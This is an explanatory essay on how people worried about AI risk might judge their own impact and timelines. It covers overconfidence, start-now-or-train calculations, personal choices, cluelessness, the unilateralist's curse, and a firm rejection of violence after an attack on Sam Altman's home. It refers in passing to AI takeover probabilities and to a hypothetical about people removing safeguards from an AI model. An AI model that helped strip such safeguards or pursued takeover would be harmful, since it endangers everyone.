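No panel of experts forecasts what one nurse's letters will achieve, but she can apply the same standard to that question. The belief that her effect is nil is much stronger than it sounds. In the invented campaign with a million supporters, each of them saved 3.2 lives on average. Suppose she thinks that the true figure for her is either 3.2 or zero. For her expected effect to be below a thousandth of a life, she must put the chance of 3.2 at less than 1 in 3,200:

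0.001 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 0.0003

So she must be more than 99.9 per cent sure that she has no effect. Few people have evidence about politics that would justify such confidence. She might instead believe that her efforts do as much harm as good, but that belief needs evidence too.

Humility also gives people reason to doubt that they will be decisive. If 10,000 people each think they have a 1 per cent chance of setting off a reaction like the one to Coxon's resignation, their estimates imply an average of 100 such reactions, but there was only one in 2026. Almost all of them must be overestimating their chances, whatever their individual reasons.

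Research on other ambitions suggests similar overconfidence. When Arnold Cooper and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 new American business owners in the 1980s, 81 per cent put their chance of success at 70 per cent or more, and a third said they were certain to succeed. About half of new American businesses close within five years.

People also claim too much credit for shared work. In 1979 Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked husbands and wives how much each contributed to household tasks, and each couple's answers usually added up to more than the whole. Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley found in 2016 that the excess grows with the size of the group, because each member remembers her own work and overlooks the work of many others. A member of a campaign with thousands of volunteers is especially likely to make this mistake.

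She can correct for it by asking what she would expect of a stranger with the same job, savings and free time who was planning the same thing. Most people find it easier to be realistic about a stranger.

### What makes people give up too soon

In 2015 Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga published experiments on what they call pseudoinefficacy. They asked people about helping children in need. Participants who also learned of other children they couldn't help felt less good about helping those they could. The researchers regard this loss of motivation as irrational, because the help was worth just as much to the children who received it.

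The size of a problem can have a similar effect. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, people thought saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp was more worthwhile when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. Someone who compares a few expected lives with eight billion is likely to feel even more strongly that those few hardly count.

Fear can also discourage people if they see nothing to do about it. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students at Yale a booklet about tetanus. About 3 per cent of those who got only the booklet went for a vaccination. When the researchers added a map to the health centre and asked students to plan a time to go, about 28 per cent went. The study was small, but a practical plan made far more difference than making the booklet more frightening.

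In 2000 Kim Witte and Mike Allen reviewed about a hundred studies of frightening health messages. The messages changed behaviour most when people believed they could do something that worked. When people didn't believe this, strong fear tended to make them avoid the subject or deny the danger. In a larger review in 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that advice on what to do made frightening messages more effective, but that the messages usually had some effect without it and did not tend to backfire.

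Most of these studies concern dangers such as smoking or disease, where one person can protect herself almost completely. Nobody can do that with AI, so feeling helpless about it is more understandable, but the feeling is still poor evidence of how much anyone can affect the collective risk.

### What makes a deadline feel closer

Forecasts with early dates spread more easily than those with late ones. A scenario that ends in 2027 is a better story than one that ends at some uncertain time in the 2040s, and it gives readers a reason to pay attention now. Someone who follows AI through podcasts and social media will therefore hear disproportionately from forecasters who predict early dates.

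It sometimes makes sense to talk more about the early dates, since people who wait to discuss them may leave it too late. But a reason to plan for a date is not necessarily a reason to believe in it, and a newcomer may stop noticing the difference after a few months in a worried community.

Groups can also attract and keep people who already share their beliefs. People who expect disaster soon are more likely to join a campaign or retrain, and those who come to doubt it are more likely to leave. The remaining members may agree partly because the doubters have left. AI companies also select for belief, since someone who thinks the work is likely to kill everyone has a reason not to take a job there.

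Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence could well arrive in 2027, but worries that others now treat that as the expected date. He also asks why so many people needed METR to tell them what the companies had already been saying. Someone who ignored the evidence for months and then changed her mind in a week may have been wrong before the change, after it, or both.

Hard work can bias people as well. According to PulseAugur's *AI Safety Advocates Urged to Reduce Effort Amidst Epistemic Uncertainty*, Elias Schmied argued on the forum LessWrong in 2026 that people who push themselves to the limit for AI safety find it harder to think clearly about whether their work helps. The more someone has put into a project, the more painful it is to discover that it achieves nothing or makes things worse. Schmied concludes that people whose work has such uncertain effects should try less hard.

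His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion. If spending 50 hours writing letters makes a nurse a poor judge of their value, she could ask a friend who hasn't written any. Spending fewer hours on the letters would reduce her bias, but also whatever good they do. People who have spent years telling others that nothing can be done may be biased too, because they have a reputation to protect.

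### What is known about AI in particular

Very little of this psychology has been tested on people worried about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi came close in 2025, with experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity's survival made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. The researchers didn't study whether participants felt able to help or later did anything.

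Newcomers' confidence rose at the Harvard event, which fits the idea that confidence can grow faster than knowledge, but the survey had no control group.

The best AI-related evidence on self-deception is still METR's trial with programmers, which covered their productivity and not political work. Someone estimating her own effect on humanity's survival has much less evidence. She can at least write down what she expects beforehand, such as a meeting with a lawmaker by March or a job interview by June, and compare it with what happens.

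## What a short deadline should change

Someone who thinks she may have little time left to help has to decide what to do differently. In the simplest case, she knows her deadline.

*Example.* Maya could join a campaign group today and do 1 unit of useful work a year. Or she could train for two years, do nothing useful in the meantime, and then do 3 units a year. (These are invented figures.) If her deadline is three years away, she does 3 units either way, because training leaves her one year of work at the higher rate:

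3 × (3 − 2) = 3

Maya should start now if she has less than three years and train first if she has more. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, an online post from January 2025, suggested that even a 30 per cent chance of very capable AI within four years could make short timelines a top priority. That may be sensible advice about which problems to work on. But if Maya were certain of having four years, which many people would call a short timeline, she should still spend the first two training, because that would give her 6 units instead of 4.

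### What a month's delay costs

The appeal by Rodriguez to spend 2027 on AI safety includes a calculation by Claire Zabel. Suppose someone has 12 months left and needs three of them to learn the field, find a job and get up to speed. She then has nine useful months. If she waits a month before starting, she has eight, so she has lost 11 per cent of the good she could still do:

1 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.11

With ten years left she would have 117 useful months, and the same delay would take away less than 1 per cent of them. But she loses one month of work in both cases, so the delay does more harm under the short deadline only if a month's work is worth more when time is short.

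A short deadline also makes it harder to justify switching at all. She would do 12 months of work if she stayed in her old job but only nine if she switched, so the new work has to be worth at least a third more per month (12 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.33). With ten years left, it would have to be worth only about 3 per cent more (120 ÷ 117 ≈ 1.03).

Rodriguez evidently thinks that AI safety work is worth far more than a third extra, since she asks people to leave malaria charities for it. Anyone who agrees should apply this week rather than in February. Zabel's calculation is based on the assumption that the switch is valuable, so it can't persuade people who doubt that they would be much more useful in the new job.

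### When the deadline is uncertain

Maya doesn't know her deadline. Suppose that it is 1.5 years away with probability p, and ten years away otherwise. These are the units of work she would do:

| | Deadline in 1.5 years | Deadline in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 1.5 | 10 |
| Train first | 0 | 24 |

Starting now gains her 1.5 units if the deadline is early and costs her 14 if it is late. It is the better choice only if

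p > 14 ÷ (14 + 1.5) ≈ 0.90

Hardly any forecasters are 90 per cent sure of a date that early. On these figures, someone who thinks the short deadline is more likely than not should still train.

That conclusion assumes that a unit of work is worth the same in both cases. If work before an early deadline is worth five times as much, the 1.5 units count as 7.5 and the required probability falls to 65 per cent. If it is worth ten times as much, the figure is 48 per cent:

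14 ÷ (14 + 7.5) ≈ 0.65

14 ÷ (14 + 15) ≈ 0.48

The multiplier matters as much as the forecast, though people who follow forecasts for months often give it no thought. Starting now is better whenever the odds of the short deadline, times the multiplier, exceed about 9.3 (14 ÷ 1.5). Going from a one-in-three chance to an even chance doubles the odds, from 1:2 to 1:1, which has the same effect as raising the multiplier from 5 to 10. Someone who gives the short deadline a one-in-three chance needs a multiplier of about 19 before she should skip the training, and someone who gives it 10 per cent needs 84.

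The probability in this calculation is the chance that Maya's own effort stops mattering within 18 months. A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive is a poor substitute for this probability. Mowshowitz lists several dates that people confuse when discussing timelines, including the date when AI takes over AI research, the date after which human decisions can no longer change the result, and the date when everyone is dead. A person writing to lawmakers needs the second date. An employee of an AI company may have an earlier deadline because, as Rodriguez points out, she has influence only until AI can do her job. If governments or companies slow development, all these dates will come later.

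### Starting now and training later

Maya has a third option, which is to work for 18 months and train afterwards if the deadline hasn't arrived. With ten years in total, she would do 1.5 units before her training and 19.5 after it:

1.5 + 3 × (10 − 1.5 − 2) = 21

That is only 3 units fewer than if she had trained first, and she still does 1.5 units if the deadline is early. A much lower probability of an early deadline is therefore enough to justify this plan.

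| Value of work before an early deadline | Start now and never train | Start now and train later |
|---|---|---|
| Same as later work | 90% | 67% |
| 5 times as much | 65% | 29% |
| 10 times as much | 48% | 17% |

With a multiplier of 5, a person who gives the short deadline a one-in-three chance should train first if her choice is final, but start now if she can train later. Whether the training will still be available in 18 months can therefore matter more than a large change in the forecast. If she starts now, she also has to notice if the deadline passes without incident, and be willing to go back to studying then.

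A shorter course may avoid the dilemma. If six months of training would make her 50% more productive, she would do 1.5 units of work before an 18-month deadline, the same as if she had started at once. If the deadline turned out to be later, she would do more than she would have without the training.

### Whether effort counts for more when time is short

In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney gives two reasons for a high multiplier. He argues that fewer people will have had the chance to work on AI safety if the crucial period comes soon, so each of them contributes more. He also thinks we can plan better for it, because AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's AI, and governments and companies will be much the same.

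The first reason can produce a large multiplier. Suppose that each doubling of the total work done on AI safety cuts the risk by the same amount. An extra year of work is then worth half as much when the total is twice as large. If the field grows by 10 per cent a year, people will do about ten times as much work in the next ten years as in the next 18 months, so the multiplier would be about 10. At 25 per cent growth, it would be about 21.

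But that leaves out the work people have already done. If the work so far equals three years of work at the field's present size, and all of it still counts, the multiplier falls to between 4 and 8. Nobody knows whether the rule about doublings holds, either. So a reasonable person could pick 4 or 21. In Maya's first choice, between starting and training, the required probability would be 70 per cent with a multiplier of 4 and 31 per cent with a multiplier of 21.

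The philosopher Toby Ord has argued for giving long timelines more attention. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gave 2038 as his median date for AI that transforms the world, with an 80 per cent range from three to a hundred years away. He thinks that because AI forecasters disagree so much, people should plan for the whole range of dates.

Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book keeps 80 per cent of its value. That loss is small compared with the differences between projects, since a person's best option is often several times as good as her second best. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be her best about half the time after she allows for AI timelines.

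Ord supports this with his own career. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Later he wrote a book on existential risk despite worrying that AI would arrive first. Both projects had time to succeed, but he already knew that when he chose them as examples. He published the essay in March 2026, before the events that led others to shorten their timelines, so one in five may now be too low.

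One reader replied that most people should focus on short timelines anyway. The reader gave about a 25 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50 per cent chance within five. The reader argued that short timelines are more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove, and that people think more practically about events that are close. Work aimed at an early date also remains fairly useful if automation comes later, while slow projects are worth little if it comes early. Another reader added that short timelines strengthen the case for slowing AI down, because researchers are less likely to solve the technical problems in time. A successful slowdown would also make the short deadline less likely.

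Ord had considered the same problem in 2014, when the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI by 2040. His paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* compares early work with late work. Early work suffers from what he calls nearsightedness, because people cannot yet see which dangers or solutions will matter. He thought this could make early specialised research worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

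There are other reasons to start early. An organisation going in the wrong direction should change course as soon as possible. A skill learned early is useful for longer, and new recruits can bring in others. Some research also has to happen in stages, and adding people doesn't speed them up much. Ord concluded that the following decade was mainly a time for building up people, money and influence, and that most of the specialised work should come later.

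Ord's 2014 reasoning now supports direct work for someone who expects transformative AI by 2028, because the danger is close enough to see. For someone who expects it in the 2040s, training and recruiting still come first. His two essays don't settle which forecast is right, but they show that the date affects what kind of work to do as well as how much.

### Is a later future worth more?

A less familiar argument concerns what happens if humanity survives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill. They argue that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the world that survives is a better one, and that the world may be better prepared in 2035 than in 2027. They each guessed the probability of passing four further tests after AI has automated AI research without taking over. These are Taylor's guesses:

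| Test | Automation by 2027 | Automation by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls almost everything | 76% | 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war | 97% | 96% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% | 65% |
| Those values survive and shape the future | 50% | 55% |
| All four | 21% | 27% |

The surviving future is worth about 1.3 times as much in the 2035 case by her figures, and about 1.5 times as much by MacAskill's. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the later case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the earlier one. If Maya could make only the same cut in both cases, her multiplier would be less than 1, and she would need to be more than 92 per cent sure of the short deadline to justify starting now and never training.

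Taylor and MacAskill call many of their inputs guesses and say that they might have reached the opposite result on another day. The adjustment also depends on caring about the quality of the distant future, so a person who only aims to stop people now alive from being killed can ignore it.

Even after this adjustment, Forethought finds it plausible that people who already understand the field and can start immediately should focus on short timelines. It advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry. Someone new to the field is in neither group. She may have a high multiplier for things she can do this month, such as calling a state legislator or helping to organise a meeting. The multiplier doesn't apply to research that would take her two years to learn, because she would produce none of it before an early deadline.

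### From "drop everything" to carrying on as usual

The most urgent advice came from Maxime Fournes of PauseAI after Coxon's resignation. He told people to spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and politicians, going to protests and speaking out. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, he asked them to call in favours and work overtime, because they had to act within "days, not weeks or months".

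Fournes based this on how long public attention would last, not on a forecast of AI progress. His request was reasonable even though he could not be sure of the date, because news stories do fade and a few days of lost sleep do little harm. Members of Congress were still working on AI in November, so supporters who missed the first week had another chance to act.

In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), Nikola Jurkovic expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2027. He defined AGI as AI able to do 95 per cent of the remote work that existed in 2022. One of his rules was "Speedrun everything", which meant that a person planning to do one job as preparation for another should consider trying for the second job straight away. But he also told readers to look after their health, because three years is too long to go without enough sleep.

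Jurkovic's advice gives some support to the powerlessness claim. He left the AI safety community off his list of important players because he thought outsiders without much money, standing or knowledge would have little leverage. He preferred jobs in the few places that would have leverage.

By late 2026, Jurkovic saw more for outsiders to do. His median date for superintelligence was perhaps early 2028, so he urged non-technical people to choose work that could pause AI development or slow it greatly within 6 to 12 months. He suggested pressing AI companies directly or lobbying California's government. He would turn to Washington after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

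In February 2026 he put his median for AGI at the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too high. In November, after METR's report, he brought it back to about the end of 2027. A student who left university because of his first forecast would have thought in February that she had left too early and in November that she had been right, though nothing about her degree or her abilities had changed.

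Anna Salamon, a co-founder of an organisation that runs workshops on clear thinking, wrote about this kind of pressure in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). Some people had told her they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because of AI. She compared skipping sleep, exercise or time with friends to borrowing from the future, and argued that how someone should borrow depends on whether the emergency will last five hours or five years. She added that it also depends on whether they already know what to do. People in a burning house know to run, but people who still have to work out a solution need enough rest and free time to think.

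*Consider Chilling Out in 2028* (2025), by a writer who goes by the name Valentine, suggests that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the world in 2028 still feels much as it did in 2025. Valentine suspected that some of the dread came from people's emotional history and not from AI. AI changed so much in 2026 that his condition may well not be met. But setting a review date in advance is useful either way, especially for someone like Maya, who plans to train later if the deadline doesn't come.

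Other people see little reason to change their lives. In a 2025 forum post, *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, a user asked readers what that would look like. One commenter defended "99% business as usual" for most people, arguing that many years would pass between AI that can do remote work and the loss of most human jobs. That argument is about employment and has little bearing on a takeover. Another commenter, a university teacher, thought AI might well become a great threat soon, but said he would carry on as before because he already spent his time on his family and on work he loved.

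*Enough about AI timelines*, an online post, recommends choosing work that makes sense whenever AI arrives, such as calling one's representatives. Its main example is campaigning for a pause, because that request doesn't depend on how capable AI has become. This is good advice for anyone who has such an option, but it doesn't help Maya, because the value of her training depends heavily on when AI arrives.

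Mowshowitz proposes a stricter test. He thinks a plan is bad if it fails when superintelligence arrives in 2027, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen that year and has no fallback if they don't. Training before starting work fails the first part of the test, and starting now with no way to return to training fails the second, but starting now and training later passes both.

The first half is too strict to apply to every individual. It would forbid Maya's training even if she gave the early deadline only a 10 per cent chance, and a movement in which nobody trained would be weak by 2030. It works better as a test of the whole movement. Some people can work on slow projects as long as enough others work on fast ones. The people with the most to gain from training are usually the youngest.

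### Five personal choices

People who expect a short deadline often face the same few decisions. The table puts them in order, starting with the easiest to undo.

| Choice | Can she undo it? | Cost if the deadline is late | Cost of not doing it if the deadline is early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing careers | Usually, if she keeps her licence and contacts | Some months of pay and useful work | Most of the work she could have done |
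| Leaving a degree | Often, if the university allows a leave of absence | A late or lost qualification | Up to 18 months of work |
| Spending savings | Only by earning the money again | Less security and a poorer old age | Money that she never used |
| Working to exhaustion | Slowly, and sometimes not completely | Months or years of poor health | Little, after the first few weeks |
| Putting off children | Not after a certain age | Fewer children than she wanted, or none | Time that she could have spent on AI |

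**Changing careers** is less drastic than it sounds, because most of the early steps can be done in the evenings. Rodriguez quotes Calum Best, who moved from global health to AI safety after the size of the decision had held him back for two years. He advises starting with one application, one conversation or one evening of reading, none of which requires confidence in a short deadline.

The risk of resigning depends on how easily someone could return to the old job. A nurse who keeps her registration can return to a ward after a year, but a violinist who gives up her chair in an orchestra may never get another. If an employer offers unpaid leave, taking it is almost always better than resigning, since it gives the employee the same months of work and a way back if she can't find a place in the new field.

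Whether to **leave a degree** depends largely on how much of it remains. If Maya were six months from her qualification, finishing would be right even if she were certain of the 18-month deadline. She would contribute 3 units in the year left after finishing, compared with 1.5 units if she left at once. With two years to go, leaving looks better if the university will take her back. A leave of absence would make this the third option in her calculation, which requires a much lower probability. She should get the terms in writing, and a student on a visa should check whether she can stay in the country.

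These figures depend on the degree tripling her usefulness. It may not if employers in her chosen field care more about finished projects than certificates, which she can check by asking a few of them before she leaves.

**Spending savings** is harder to reverse because of lost growth. Suppose that Maya has $30,000 and can live on $2,500 a month, so that it would pay for a year of unpaid work. Left alone for 30 years, with a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, the money would grow to about $130,000:

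$30,000 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ $130,000

If the deadline is early, using the money to free her own time may do more good than giving it away. Forethought expects capable people to be scarcer than money on short timelines. Spending three months of savings on a serious attempt to enter the field is a limited risk, but spending the whole sum could leave her short of money in old age if the deadline is later than she expected.

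Expecting superintelligence soon is also a weak reason to stop saving for retirement. Savings become useless to her only if she dies or money stops mattering, and each is less likely than the arrival of superintelligence. If she puts the chance of either at 10 per cent, each dollar saved is worth 10 per cent less to her, a loss of about two years' growth. Going into debt is worse than spending savings. Jurkovic warns people who work on AI safety against debt because it can disqualify them from a security clearance.

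**Working to exhaustion** tends to fail even when the deadline really is short. Imagine that Maya works such long hours that she does 40 per cent more for six months, and then has to drop to half her normal output. Over 18 months she does

1.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2 units

compared with 1.5 if she had kept normal hours. The long hours would pay only if her deadline were less than about 11 months away. Real losses may start sooner. The economist John Pencavel studied records of British munitions workers in the First World War, who had every reason to hurry, and found that they produced little more in 70 hours a week than in 56. Factory work differs from writing to legislators or testing AI models, but tiredness is unlikely to do less damage to work that needs judgement.

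A sprint before a vote or after a resignation like Coxon's is different, as long as it has an end date. That exception doesn't cover someone who has been working at that pace since September and sees no end to it.

**Having children** is the choice where a mistake about the date can be permanent. Rodriguez writes that she would like to spend the next year working normal hours and "thinking about maybe having a second kid". She says she won't, because she couldn't live with herself if it turned out to be the last year and she hadn't given it everything. She doesn't ask readers to do the same.

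The risk of waiting to have a child depends on the woman's age. Dik Habbema and colleagues calculated in 2015 that a couple who want a 90 per cent chance of having one child without IVF should start trying by the time the woman is 32, or 27 if they want two. A woman of 26 who wants one child can wait 18 months to see how AI develops without reducing her chances much, but at 39 the same delay could mean she never has one.

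Mowshowitz, who has written extensively about AI risk, advised worried readers in 2023 to have children if they wanted them. He thought that a life that might be cut short was still worth having, and that children give their parents something to protect. Others may feel that they can't bring a child into so much danger, which is a moral and personal judgement that a forecast can't settle. But someone who wants a child may be waiting only because she expects the world to end in 2027, and even most of the forecasters who frighten her think it probably won't.

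## When one person's action can make things worse

In weighing whether to start now or train first, Maya assumed that her work would reduce the risk. But people who agree that AI is dangerous often disagree about whether a particular action makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Uncertainty about the direction of an effect is called sign uncertainty, because the estimated effect could have a plus or a minus sign.

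### Three disputes about AI

Some people think that early warnings about AI helped start the race their authors feared. Transformer writes that *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had also helped motivate the founding, and had helped the AI company DeepMind find funding. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety.

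But large companies had their own reasons to build such systems. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals at recognising images by a wide margin, and Google bought DeepMind two years later. Google researchers then designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, mainly to improve translation. Somebody would probably have built on this work without Bostrom or Yudkowsky, though perhaps some years later. Their warnings also drew many people into AI safety, and nobody has a good way to tell whether the resulting research was worth any time lost.

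Safety research can also make AI more useful, and so more profitable. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method that has people compare a model's outputs, then trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI applied it to language models and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. Later that year OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, whose release set off a rush of investment.

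Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that companies would soon have found similar methods anyway and that researchers had to try the simple approach before they could study the harder problems. Both points are plausible, but he was judging his own work.

Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability. A project that improves such a score may only be making the model more capable. Researchers can lower this risk by choosing problems that greater ability alone does not solve.

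How alarm affects opponents is just as hard to judge. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. Many technology companies and investors fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had opposed the bill, helped launch Leading the Future. Newsom also signed SB 53 that year, a milder bill by the same senator that now protects some AI company employees who report dangers. SB 1047 may have provoked a richer opponent, prepared the way for SB 53, or both. The industry would probably have resisted any serious limit, however calmly people argued for it.

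### Simple and complex cluelessness

Every action has effects that nobody can foresee. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her slightly shifts when other people arrive at places, which changes whom they meet and eventually which children are born. One result might be an extra dictator in the 22nd century.

Such effects do not fade with time. If 10,000 of them each do one unit of good or harm at random, on average they will add up to about 80 units of net good or net harm. That could easily outweigh the good of helping one person across a road.

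But the passer-by has no reason to think that helping is more likely to produce the dictator than walking on. For every story in which helping leads to one, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on does. So the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expected value, though they almost certainly won't in reality. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless, because the passer-by can decide based on the effects she can foresee.

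Complex cluelessness arises when we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is paying for bed nets that protect children from malaria. The nets save lives, but they may also change the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are about different things, so they do not cancel out as the stories about the dictator do.

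A campaign to pause AI looks like a complex case, because a pause could give researchers time to make AI safe or let a less careful developer catch up.

*Example.* The invented campaign with a million supporters, which changes the risk by 400 microdooms for better or worse, lowers it by 160 on average if the chance of its backfiring is 30 per cent. But one supporter thinks that chance could be anywhere between 30 and 60 per cent, and has no reason to choose any particular number in that range. At 60 per cent, the expected reduction in risk is negative:

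400 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −80 microdooms

She can't say whether the campaign does more good than harm. She could choose 45 per cent because it is in the middle, but then her answer would depend on an arbitrary choice.

DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also called *Cluelessness*, argues that this problem affects every choice meant to benefit everyone, wherever and whenever they live. Many of the consequences have not occurred to us. He rejects the assumption that these unknown consequences cancel out, because discovering one new consideration would change what we should expect of the others.

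If nobody can tell whether campaigning is better or worse than doing nothing, that uncertainty is no reason to do nothing. Staying silent has effects too, since it leaves lawmakers to hear mainly from lobbyists. Cluelessness also doesn't support the claim that one person is powerless, because someone whose actions might do great good or great harm has power.

DiGiovanni thinks that what we do can still matter, and that values such as honesty and compassion can guide someone who is clueless about the total effects of her actions. *Beyond Intervention and Inaction* accepts his premises but argues that concern for everyone's good can guide action too, because people have more options than intervening in some specific way or doing nothing.

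Greaves points out that everyday decisions, such as whether to take a job or have a child, also have good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people use their judgement and accept that the choice is partly arbitrary. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes. If so, the problem also applies to simple acts such as helping an old lady across a road, and is no special reason to avoid working on AI.

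The difficulty is smaller for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because she only has to look a few decades ahead. She can also choose actions with no strong argument against them. It is hard to see, for example, how protecting employees who report dangers would make extinction more likely.

### When one person can act for everyone

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported one or two dozen rabbits from England and released them in Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

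Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a general problem. When several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everybody, the one who most overestimates its benefits decides whether it happens.

Suppose that 20 people have each discovered how to remove the safeguards from a powerful AI model, and that publishing the discovery would do more harm than good. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging that it would do good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

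1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

| People who could act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

The discovery probably still gets out, even though 19 in 20 people judge correctly on average. In practice, their mistakes would be correlated because people in the same field read the same things. That makes it less likely that anyone publishes, but more likely that several people do if a bad argument becomes popular.

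The problem also works in reverse. If a treaty takes effect only when every government ratifies it, one government that wrongly believes it is harmful can block it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **Talk to the others.** People who could take the same step should share their evidence and reasoning first, unless sharing the information is itself the danger.
- **Allow for being the most optimistic.** A person should imagine that everyone else has considered the step and decided against it, and ask whether she would still trust her own estimate. In one version of their model, each of four people should act only if the benefit she sees is as large as the typical error in such estimates.
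- **Leave the decision to a group.** She can follow a law, an institution or a majority vote even if she still thinks it is wrong. If no vote is possible, she can ask herself how one would go.

Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should have a vote. Counting only the people able to take the step is simple, but it ignores everyone else the step would affect. This matters for AI because the heads of the frontier companies are a small group who could each endanger everyone else. The argument therefore applies far more to them than to a worried nurse.

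A strict rule against acting alone would have stopped some admirable people. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote including outsiders might have favoured him, and that people may be more likely to remember lone acts that went well than ones that went badly. But they concede that following their principle throughout history might not have made the world better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them.

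Even people with the authority to act can fail if they don't find out how others will react. In November 2023 four directors of OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats. Whether or not their complaint was justified, the directors ended up with less control over the company.

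The unilateralist's curse does not apply to voting, writing to a lawmaker or joining a peaceful march, because none of these lets one person decide the outcome for everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues recommend voting as one remedy for the curse, since others can outvote a person who is mistaken. A letter supporting a bad bill can still do a little harm, but the bill passes only if many other people support it too.

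### Why a short deadline does not justify violence

In April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt, according to SFist. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that a 20-year-old man pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges. In July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco, and his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned the attack.

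Attacking people to slow AI down is wrong, even if the attacker believes that little time is left. People have a right not to be attacked, and they don't lose it because a stranger has calculated that hurting them would do good. The usual exception is for defending someone against an immediate attack when nothing less would stop it. A forecast that AI may kill people next year is not an immediate attack, and there are still many lawful ways to oppose AI companies.

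Nobody could know that an attack on an executive would save lives, because the company would still have its staff, machines and investors, and it would appoint a successor. This makes it different from diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, where whoever pulls the lever knows that it will save five lives.

There is also good reason to distrust the judgement of anyone who concludes that violence is justified. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a million people fear an AI catastrophe and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly reaching that conclusion. About ten of them will reach it, so one person's conviction is very weak evidence that violence is justified. Nearly everyone who shares her fear rejects violence, including people who have studied the danger for decades, and that is much stronger evidence that she is mistaken.

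Fear, isolation and lack of sleep make such mistakes more likely. Anyone who starts to think that violence is the only option left should talk to a friend or a doctor straight away. A short deadline makes caution more important, because it leaves less time to repair the damage from a mistake.

### What violence does to a cause

In a 2020 paper on Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s, the political scientist Omar Wasow found that counties near nonviolent protests later voted more Democratic, by roughly 2 percentage points. He also used rainfall, as the study of the Tea Party rallies did, to measure the effect of the violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968. He estimated that these protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, which may have been enough to elect Richard Nixon that November.

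Other evidence suggests that riots do not always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that voters in Los Angeles had become more willing to spend money on public schools after the 1992 riot.

In 2018 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published an experiment in which about 800 people read news reports about white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When a report described the anti-racists as violent, readers found them less reasonable, supported them less, and supported the white nationalists more.

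However, the same researchers reported in 2022 that when one group in a movement used radical tactics, people became more favourable to a moderate group in the same movement, because it looked reasonable by comparison. But the public may not distinguish the groups so clearly outside an experiment. Reporters soon linked the man accused of attacking Altman's home to PauseAI because he had reportedly posted 34 messages on its public forum.

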